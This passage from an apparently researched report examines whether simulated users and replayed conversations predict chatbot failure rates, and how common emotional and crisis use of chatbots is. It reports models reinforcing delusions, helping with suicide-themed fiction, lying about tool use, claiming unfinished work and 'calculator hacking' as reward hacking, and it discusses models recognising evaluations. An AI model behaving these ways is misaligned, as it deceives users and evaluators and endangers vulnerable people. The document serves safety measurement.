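| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% |
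| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% |

Qwen's success rate varies by a factor of 2.8 depending on the simulated user, a difference far larger than the margins of error of about three to four points. The two assistants look equally good with the first WildChat release, but Qwen looks clearly better with ShareGPT.

All the rates are low because the user models had to reveal each problem in messages of 3 to 25 words without copying it, the assistant had at most eight replies, and both assistants are small. The rows can still be compared, but stronger assistants might cope with all seven kinds of user and show a smaller spread. As in the earlier experiment by Naous and colleagues, no real people tried the same task, so nobody knows which row is closest to the rate for real users.

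Testing a user model on held-out conversations from its own collection doesn't show whether it represents real users either. Each of the seven models had the lowest perplexity on the collection it was trained on. The HH-RLHF model had the best score of all on its own users and the worst on users from the other collections, perhaps because crowdworkers following instructions write predictable prompts.

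Researchers who have some conversations from the population they care about have a partial remedy. For each of seven target collections, Suh and Chang used a classifier to pick similar training conversations from the other six. User models trained on these conversations predicted the target's users better than models trained on the same number of random conversations. For three targets, models trained on half as many selected conversations beat those trained on the full random set. However, the classifier needs examples from the target, and an outsider who wants to imitate ChatGPT's users has none from its production traffic. The study covers only English.

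### Simulated patients and real people

A randomised trial provides the human comparison that the maths and programming tests lack. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one.

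Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. They then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

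People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. One reason was that they gave the chatbot incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only some of the important details, though in seven of those the person supplied more later. The other reason was that people often didn't write down the relevant conditions the chatbots mentioned. The chatbots mentioned at least one in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants wrote one down.

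The simulated patients were models given the same scenarios and chatbots as the people. They did much better than the people and were far more uniform. People given the same scenario disagreed with one another, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients chose the right action in either all ten runs or none.

Besides being overly optimistic, the simulation was little use for identifying which scenarios cause trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o were ten percentage points better at choosing an action, real people were only about three points better on average. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated.

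The data are from August to October 2024, and much better models have since replaced all three. The simulated patients were prompted assistants, so the trial is not evidence against models trained to simulate users. The human participants were paid volunteers pretending to have a headache, and Bean and colleagues note that the trial leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. People who are ill and frightened might describe their symptoms more carefully than the volunteers did, or much less carefully.

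### Reaching dangerous conversations safely

Researchers can use simulated users to run tests that no ethics board would approve with suicidal people. In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tested chatbots with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them written as difficult edge cases. These simulated users had more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with a group of more than 30 clinical experts.

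The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and that they directed people to human support more often.

Most of the remaining failures occurred when the user presented the situation as a task. Recent models still helped with fiction that appeared to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may now both urge the user to seek help and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A judge that only checked for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

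Simulation is the right method for this comparison because every model faced the same 157 simulated people. A change in who uses chatbots therefore can't explain the improvement, as it could in real logs. The main uncertainty is about the older models, which Transluce could reach only through the developer API. The consumer apps that people used at the time may have had other safeguards. In the newer apps it could test, Transluce found that the models were not generally safer than through the API, apart from banners pointing to sources of help.

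Transluce also tried to avoid the overly tidy users that Naous and colleagues describe. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Google DeepMind did not supply patterns, but all three companies gave Transluce access to compare their apps with their APIs. Patterns from real chats are a better guide to how users behave than a researcher's imagination. They are probably least informative about the rarest conversations, because a company has few examples to summarise and more reason to worry about identifying someone.

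Moore, who led the study of 19 people with delusional spirals, came to doubt that simulation was enough. In an earlier study, his team had found that GPT-4o would sympathise with a user about a job and then answer an ominous question about New York's bridges. He told Tech Policy Press that he then wanted to see how such problems arose in real people's conversations. The logs he collected show how spirals develop over weeks or months. The simulated conversations in Transluce's test averaged about 20 messages, which is too short to reproduce that development.

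### A failure rate without a frequency

A simulation can measure how often a model fails in a certain kind of conversation, but not what share of real traffic is of that kind.

Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 20% of simulated conversations, and the simulation is perfectly realistic. A service with a billion conversations a week would have 20,000 such failures if one conversation in 10,000 fits the simulated scenario, but only 200 if one in a million does. Running another 50,000 simulations would make the 20% estimate more precise, but it would not reduce this hundredfold uncertainty because simulations do not measure how often the scenario occurs.

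An average over several scenarios also depends on their mix. SIM-VAIL found the most concerning behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and the least with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the equal weights in its grid affect any overall score.

The weights can also change which model ranks best. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures. The ranking changed with the age context and the weight given to each measure. A developer needs to know who its users are to tell which model would do them less harm.

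A large number of simulated conversations can also be misleading when a test finds no failures. Transluce ran roughly 650 conversations per model variant, or about four for each of its 157 simulated users. If a model never failed in 650 independent conversations, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.5%. But if a model treats the same simulated user the same way every time, as nearly always happened in the trial by Bean and colleagues, the test has only 157 independent cases and the bound is about 1.9%. Both bounds apply only to people like the 157 that Transluce invented.

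To supply the missing share, a provider would have to search its logs for conversations that match the simulated ones and report how many it found. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania includes many mild or ambiguous cases, and it counts users rather than conversations. Multiplying it by a failure rate from deliberately difficult simulated users would probably overstate the harm per user.

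## Checking WildChat against production traffic

Researchers outside an AI company can run a new model on WildChat conversations and count its failures, but they can't compare that count with the failures the company's own users encounter. OpenAI made that comparison in June 2026. It tested how well its own recent ChatGPT conversations predict a new model's failure rates, then repeated the test with WildChat.

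### How replay works

Both tests use replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each one, they keep the prefix (the conversation up to and including that message) and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
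4. A grader checks each reply for a fixed list of failures. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. After the model's release, the same grader checks its replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone told GPT-5.2 about a cough, answered two questions about it and then asked whether to stop taking their blood pressure tablets. A replay gives GPT-5.4 this conversation and has it answer the last question. The person never sees the new answer, so the replay can't show how they would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

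The 1.3 million conversations include about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's "production" sample is the filtered traffic described earlier, which excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, Codex, attached files and OpenAI's own staff, among other things. The woman's conversation about her father's discharge letter could be in the sample if she pasted the letter, but not if she attached it.

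### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The grader looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the others involve misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that the new model would fail as often as the previous one.

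Challenging Prompts covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts seven (54%).

Extremism accounts for part of this gap. No model produced extremist content on the Challenging Prompts, so that test couldn't predict any of the three large changes in extremism, while replay predicted all three. Of the ten other large changes, replay was right on nine and Challenging Prompts on seven. Of the 14 smaller changes, replay was right on eight and Challenging Prompts on nine, so neither did much better than chance.

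OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of estimate/true rate and true rate/estimate. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, estimates of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by 1.5×. The paper reports that same 1.5× as the median error across the GPT-5 series, but some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

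| Failure | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

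Someone could use GPT-5.2's rates as a forecast without running the new model. Replay was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the hypothesis that replay is more accurate overall (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine.

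The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here K is the number of failures, N the number of replies and p the forecast rate, and lower scores are better. Common failures dominate the average, so the overall result is weak evidence about how well replay forecasts rare and serious failures. For example, the difference between the two forecasts on made-up facts counted about 700 times as much as their difference on self-harm.

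The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but some of the work was done after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, improved the replay set-up, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made replay look worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, included an early version of the forecasts. The forecast for harassment was about 47 in 100,000 replies, and the rate measured later was 63. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the early forecast was for the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards.

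### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. Someone who asks for 8% of 14,350 may get the right number but wrongly think the model looked something up. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted.

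OpenAI could have found the habit before releasing GPT-5.1 by replaying older conversations with the model. When Williams and colleagues later did this, their audit for problems not defined in advance detected the habit. They call this limited evidence that the audit works, because it covers one fairly common behaviour and they ran the test in hindsight.

For GPT-5.4, replay underestimated the rate of the same habit by a factor of 21, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

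### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test set-up differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release period:

forecast / true rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / true rate)

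The first factor reflects the change in conversations, because the model and set-up stay the same. The second reflects the change in set-up, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same.

Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 6 times in 100,000 on the old prefixes, 12 times on the new ones and 24 times in production. Each factor is one half, so the forecast is four times too low. If the production rate were 6 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

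The largest errors came mainly from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software differed from ChatGPT's own, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are also hard to reproduce, because a web search today may not return what it returned in March. Calculator hacking is especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on a web tool.

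The change in conversations caused only a small error, which is encouraging, but those prefixes were at most a few months old. Failure rates also varied while each model was on ChatGPT, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. The most recent conversations may therefore give the best forecasts, though some of the variation could come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT during those months.

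OpenAI has kept using the method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median set-up error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for other misbehaviour. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so set-up errors that affect both equally cancel out. However, it could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly because it had changed its software too much.

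### Do models suspect a replay is a test?

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay reduces this problem because the prefixes come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations as real traffic or evaluations. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests. The conventional tests seem to have been recognisable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

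The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for thoughts about how somemight grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations involved schoolwork or people trying out the model. The comparison didn't include Chatbot Arena or WildChat. Chatbot Arena prompts would probably be mistaken for evaluations more often, because people use the site to try out models. A model from 2026 might also mistake WildChat conversations for evaluations because the prefixes are full of GPT-3.5's replies.

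Newer models may also be more likely to reason about being evaluated when they use tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, with another model simulating the tool results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. A mix of models produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. OpenAI also found that rates of reasoning about grading or monitoring were almost identical in production and simulation.

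In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter points out that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious in both real and simulated sessions, so a model's suspicion doesn't always mean that the simulation is unrealistic.

### Replaying WildChat instead

Sheahan and Carroll replaced ChatGPT prefixes with about 100,000 random WildChat conversations. Five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) wrote new final replies. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers then compared each failure rate with the same model's rate in production, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

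WildChat's estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, a closer match than one would expect from volunteers' conversations that were two to three years old. Across all the models, the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

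The failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so a source can achieve a fairly good correlation just by separating failures that occur once in a few hundred replies from those that occur once in 100,000.

Comparing models on the same failure is harder. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their real rates and by their WildChat rates, then measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third in an otherwise identical ranking gives 0.6, so the WildChat rankings were typically partly right. Williams and colleagues ran a related test with three models, in which WildChat data correctly indicated the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

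These results can be consistent with the Copilot comparison, in which WildChat's mix of purposes was far from that of a mainstream assistant, because the mix matters less when a model fails about as often in one kind of conversation as in another. If a model invents facts at a similar rate in cover letters and travel plans, for example, WildChat would give a decent estimate of that rate despite having too many cover letters. Its estimate would be much worse for a failure confined to a kind of conversation that it mostly lacks.

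Sheahan and Carroll don't specify whether they used the full version of WildChat or the open one, which leaves out conversations with toxic messages. An outsider with only the open version may therefore not get the same accuracy for disallowed content.

### Why the post and the paper give different averages

Sheahan and Carroll's blog post and the paper by Williams and colleagues came out together but give different errors for WildChat. The paper reports an average error of 2.44× for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. The post gives "roughly 3×" for the same three models, which seems to have been rounded up out of caution.

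The gap is wider for misalignment, the group of categories that includes deception and calculator hacking. The post attributes its differences from the paper in this group to the two models it added, o3 and GPT-5.

| Average WildChat error for misalignment | Paper, three models | Post, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the chain of thought | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Grader does not see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

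If every model counts equally and nothing else differs, o3 and GPT-5 must have had an average error of about 5.3× to raise the overall figure from 2.5× to 3.6×. These are the two oldest models, so their users were closest in time to WildChat's. The age of WildChat's conversations therefore can't fully explain its errors.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought, so the second row is closer to their situation. The error varied widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. Without the chain of thought, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

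### What a threefold error means

Suppose a replay of WildChat predicts a failure in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the prediction is off by a factor of 3. The true rate is then about 3.3 or 30 per 100,000. On a service that sends a billion replies a week, that would mean about 33,000 or 300,000 failures a week instead of the predicted 100,000.

The 3× error is also only an average. A factor of 11 covers 95% of the estimates, so with an estimate of 10 in 100,000, the production rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 110 in 100,000. Some of this uncertainty comes from chance, because the estimate rests on only ten failures that the grader found in the whole WildChat sample. With so few, the rate for WildChat-like conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 in 100,000.

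This is accurate enough to show that one kind of failure is a hundred times as common as another, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a new model meets a fixed limit, such as 20 failures in 100,000.

A WildChat estimate may also be too rough to detect a change between successive models. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content that Williams and colleagues list for three releases, only four were larger than 3×. A comparison can still be more accurate than the separate estimates, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out. An outsider should therefore run both models on the same WildChat conversations rather than compare one model's WildChat rate with the company's published rate for the other.

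### Failures that involve tools and tasks

WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most connected to agentic use.

The 37× figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6× average for misalignment. The six categories make up most of the eight misalignment categories, so if their errors averaged 37× or more, the overall average would be at least 28×. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37× a comparison of "raw" errors and do not explain the calculation. Dividing by a few estimates close to zero could produce such a large ratio. The six categories also did significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, so the weakness is probably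 real even if 37× exaggerates it.

In the real rates that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, these categories account for about three quarters of all the failures the grader flagged, including the four most common.

The true rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where most conversations are not agentic. WildChat would probably be a worse guide to rates in Codex, because WildChat's prefixes contain no search results or edited files that a new model could misreport.

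A developer can partly solve this problem for its own traffic. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, with a second model simulating the tools. A judge was shown each real session alongside a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Outsiders who work from WildChat have none of this material.

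### The same ranking as Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare OpenAI's models with those of three other companies. Fifteen models answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with a chart of scores from Petri, the tool that uses an auditor model to invent risky scenarios.

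Eleven models appeared in both the Petri and WildChat tests, and their rankings were nearly identical. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This is surprising because the tests have little in common. Petri is designed to provoke deception and sabotage over many turns, whereas 3% of the WildChat sample consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in dangerous situations. Alternatively, ordinary faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily may largely determine Petri's overall score, so that both tests mostly measure general quality. In that case, a good WildChat ranking would be little help in predicting whether a model would sabotage its developer's work.

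Improvement over time could also explain much of the agreement. Newer models tended to score better on both tests, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models similarly. A stricter check would compare models released within a few months of each other. The mean correlation of 0.57 for OpenAI's own models suggests that such comparisons are harder, though it came from a different test.

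Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The order barely changed when they used a judge based on o3 instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a test with another company's judge would be more convincing. The comparison also has no production data from the other three companies. It therefore shows that the WildChat and Petri results agree, but not that either test predicts how often those companies' users see bad behaviour.

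### How far the result applies

The 3× figure comes from one company's models. WildChat contains conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may predict failures in ChatGPT better than in Claude or Gemini. Williams and colleagues leave this question open and encourage other companies to run the same check. Sheahan and Carroll's test also included ChatGPT's safeguards around the model, which an outsider using the developer API may not be able to reproduce.

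The same grader labelled both WildChat and production traffic, so the agreement between them does not rule out grader error. The test shows that WildChat can roughly predict what OpenAI's grader will find in ChatGPT. To check the grader, people would need to read a sample of the replies, including some that it passed.

Replay also tests one reply at a time, so, like *DelusionEval*, it can't show whether a new model would have let a delusion develop. Most WildChat conversations are too short even to test how a model responds to a long history.

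Finally, a forecast covers only failures that someone has defined. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is meant to find the others, but it misses rare ones. With 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues expected it to find new types that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming it catches every type that appears at least ten times.

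## How common emotional and crisis use is, by source

Estimates of how often people turn to AI for emotional support or in a crisis range from 0.01% to 11%. The sources count different things in different groups of people.

The *Harvard Business Review* publishes a yearly list of the most common uses of generative AI. Marc Zao-Sanders compiles it from accounts that people post online, a method he calls social listening. Therapy and companionship ranked second in 2024 and first in 2025, according to A Learning Day's *How people are really using Gen AI now* (2025). *New Data on How We're Really Using AI* (Gavett, 2026) announced a third list in June 2026. According to *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*, a summary by the data company Neodata, this list drew on nearly 13,000 cases and again ranked therapy and emotional support first.

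ChatGPT's logs seem to contradict these lists. The 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games or role-play. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites both figures and calls it a myth that AI is becoming our therapist and companion.

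Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of Claude conversations are emotional. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports about 6% for a different category. OpenAI has estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of a crisis.

| Source | Share | Population | What counts | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
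| *Harvard Business Review*, 2025 | about 4% of use cases | People who describe their AI use in public forums | Therapy and companionship | Uses that nobody posts about |
| *Harvard Business Review*, 2026 | 11% of use cases | People who post on Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube | Therapy and emotional support | Uses that nobody posts about |
| OpenAI, message sample | 1.9% of messages | Logged-in adults on consumer plans | Relationships and personal reflection | Under-18s, business accounts, people who opted out of training |
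| OpenAI, message sample | 0.4% of messages | The same | Games and role-play | The same |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2.9% of conversations | Adults on Claude's Free and Pro plans | Personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic or sexual role-play | Content creation, very short role-play |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about 6% of conversations, one per user | Claude.ai users | Asking what to do in one's own life | Requests for facts or general opinions |
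| OpenAI, crisis estimates | 0.15% of weekly users | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Implicit signs |
| OpenAI, crisis estimates | 0.07% of weekly users | The same | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Depression and other conditions |
| OpenAI, crisis estimates | 0.15% of weekly users | The same | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Attachment that OpenAI considers healthy |

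### Why therapy tops the Harvard Business Review lists

In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) explains that therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his 2025 data, even though they ranked first, because the data had well over 100 categories. He considers this close to OpenAI's 1.9% and attributes the remaining difference to method. But his figure is a share of online accounts of AI use and OpenAI's is a share of messages, so there is no particular reason for them to match.

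The ranking also depends on how finely the author divides each activity. Zao-Sanders puts coding as a whole at 8%, about twice the share of therapy and companionship. But the list splits coding into entries such as generating code and improving code, so no single coding entry comes first. The list also splits some personal uses, with "find purpose" and "healthier living" separate from therapy.

Most categories are so small that their ranks are unstable. The top 20 cover more than half of the 2025 cases, so the others average well under 1% each. Healthier living rose from 75th place to 10th in a year, and generating code rose from 47th to 5th. A modest number of extra posts could cause changes that large.

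People are also more likely to post about some uses than others. Getting help from a chatbot during a divorce usually makes a better story than having it fix a spreadsheet formula. If 2% of all AI use were for emotional support, and people were five times as likely to post about it as about anything else, it would make up about 9% of posts (10 of every 108).

Neodata reports that therapy's share grew from 5% to 11% between the last two lists. More people may have used AI for therapy, but people may also have become more willing to talk about it, especially after a year of news stories on the subject. A change in the mix of websites could also have raised the share.

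The posts contain things that usage logs lack, because people write under aliases about matters they might not discuss elsewhere and sometimes return to explain how things turned out. Zao-Sanders points out that headlines about "AI psychosis" appeared within months of his 2025 list. He attributes them to AI's profound effect on a few people, some of whom had described their experiences on Reddit. A safety researcher reading such posts could have learned of the problem before any company published a figure for it.

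### What the 1.9% and 0.4% contain

OpenAI's classifier gives each message only one topic, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother will probably count as writing, and a question about how to sleep after a bereavement as practical guidance. The relationships category can also include a cheerful question about a first date. The 1.9% could therefore be higher or lower than the actual share of messages from people who are upset.

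OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls self-expression a "niche" topic, yet classes 11% of use as "expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. Despite the similar label, "expressing" can include even a joke or a remark about last night's match. Emotional use can therefore look common or rare depending on whether someone quotes the 11% or the 0.4%.

The 0.4% for games and role-play combines fantasy adventures and word games with some companionship. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, the category includes treating the chatbot as a girlfriend. A person who simply confides in ChatGPT as a friend might be counted under relationships instead.

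Press reports have also presented shares of messages as shares of people. Gizmodo wrote that 0.4% of *people* talked to the chatbot about relationships and personal reflections, but that figure is the share of messages about games and role-play. Gizmodo did ask whether people who use a chatbot this way send more messages than others, and any estimate of how many such people there are depends heavily on the answer.

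OpenAI's public data includes no direct update of either figure, because the published topics merge both categories into "Self-expression". Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of consumer messages about work fell steadily until December 2025, but the personal messages that replaced them include requests about recipes and homework as well as relationship problems.

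### Anthropic's 2.9% and 6%

Anthropic's 2025 study used the system now called Anthropic Insights to analyze about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April. It found 131,484 "affective" conversations, in which people sought a personal exchange for emotional or psychological reasons. Most of these involved coaching or advice about relationships with other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic says the last figure reflects Claude's training, which discourages such role-play, so it can't be applied to companion apps.

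Before looking for affective conversations, the researchers removed those mainly about creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogues. This makes sense if the aim is to find people who treat Claude as someone to talk to, but the filter would probably also remove many conversations in which someone in distress asks for fiction about their own suicide. Recent models still handled such requests badly in Transluce's tests.

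The definition is broad in other ways. Coaching includes job-search strategy as well as questions about the meaning of life. Some of the counselling conversations came from people preparing clinical documents, although the grader's instructions excluded work about counselling.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people checked Claude's labels on 100 conversations and agreed with it on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. All 100 came from users who had chosen to share data, for example by sending feedback, so these conversations may have been easier or harder to label than ordinary ones. If Claude wrongly labelled 1% of non-affective conversations as affective, about a third of the 2.9% of conversations it counted as affective would be mistakes.

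The researchers also had Claude judge whether conversations were emotionally significant to the user. About 86% of those it judged significant also fell into an affective category. The other 14% often involved medical information, dreams or poetry, topics the study deliberately excluded. A frightened person's question about a biopsy result could therefore be missing from the 2.9%.

Anthropic concludes that a small number of heavy users did not drive the results, because no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sparse sample can include few repeat conversations even from heavy users. If 10,000 people each had 100 companionship conversations in two weeks, a sample of one conversation in 1,000 would contain about 1,000 conversations from roughly 950 people, or 1.05 each, even though all of them were very heavy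 users. Anthropic acknowledges that such users may exist. The study did not analyze individual users over time, nor did it examine extreme use or the reinforcement of delusions.

The 6% from 2026 is the share of Claude conversations that a grader classified as requests for guidance on what people should do in their own lives, so it does not mean that emotional use has doubled. The category would include someone wondering whether to pay off a credit card but might leave out someone who was lonely and just wanted to talk. The sample was 1 million conversations from March and April, reduced to about 639,000 by keeping one per user. Health and careers made up over half of the guidance conversations. Relationships made up 12%, or about 0.7% of all conversations in the sample.

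The higher figures from InVivoGPT (5.7% of conversations for mental health) and OpenRouter (over half of open-weight models' tokens for role-play) cover different groups of users from Anthropic's, so they don't contradict its figures.

### How 2% of messages can involve a tenth of users

The share of users can be worked out from the share of messages if one more number is known:

share of users = share of messages × (average messages per user ÷ relevant messages per person who sends any)

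Zao-Sanders puts ChatGPT's use at about 800 million weekly users and 20 billion messages a week, an average of 25 messages per user. If 1.9% of those messages concern relationships and personal reflection, users send 380 million such messages a week. The number of people sending them depends on how many each person sends.

| Relationship messages per person per week | People sending them | Share of weekly users |
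|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 million | 24% |
| 5 | 76 million | 9.5% |
| 25 | 15 million | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.8 million | 0.5% |

The 1.9% of messages could come from nearly a quarter of users or from one in 200. OpenAI has not published the number needed to tell which, but it has published the shares of both messages and users for other subjects. Healthcare accounts for just over 5% of messages and a quarter of weekly users, or about five health messages for each of those users. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT accounts for 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users, which is also about five messages each.

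If relationships follow the same pattern, a rough guess is that one in ten weekly users raises them. People may write more messages about a failing marriage than about a rash, which would lower the share of users. Counting over a month instead of a week would raise it.

Surveys can estimate the share of people who use AI for emotional support by asking them directly. In a Pew survey, 12% of American teenagers said they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. But people are poor judges of their own AI use. In one study, the correlation between the AI use people reported and the use in their browsing records was only 0.33, which means that differences in reported use accounted for about a ninth of the differences in recorded use. Browsing records may miss phone apps, which could explain some of the mismatch. Reports of emotional use could be even less reliable, since some people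 would rather not admit to it.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

A share of 0.15% looks negligible, but ChatGPT has a very large number of users:

800 million weekly users × 0.15% = 1.2 million people

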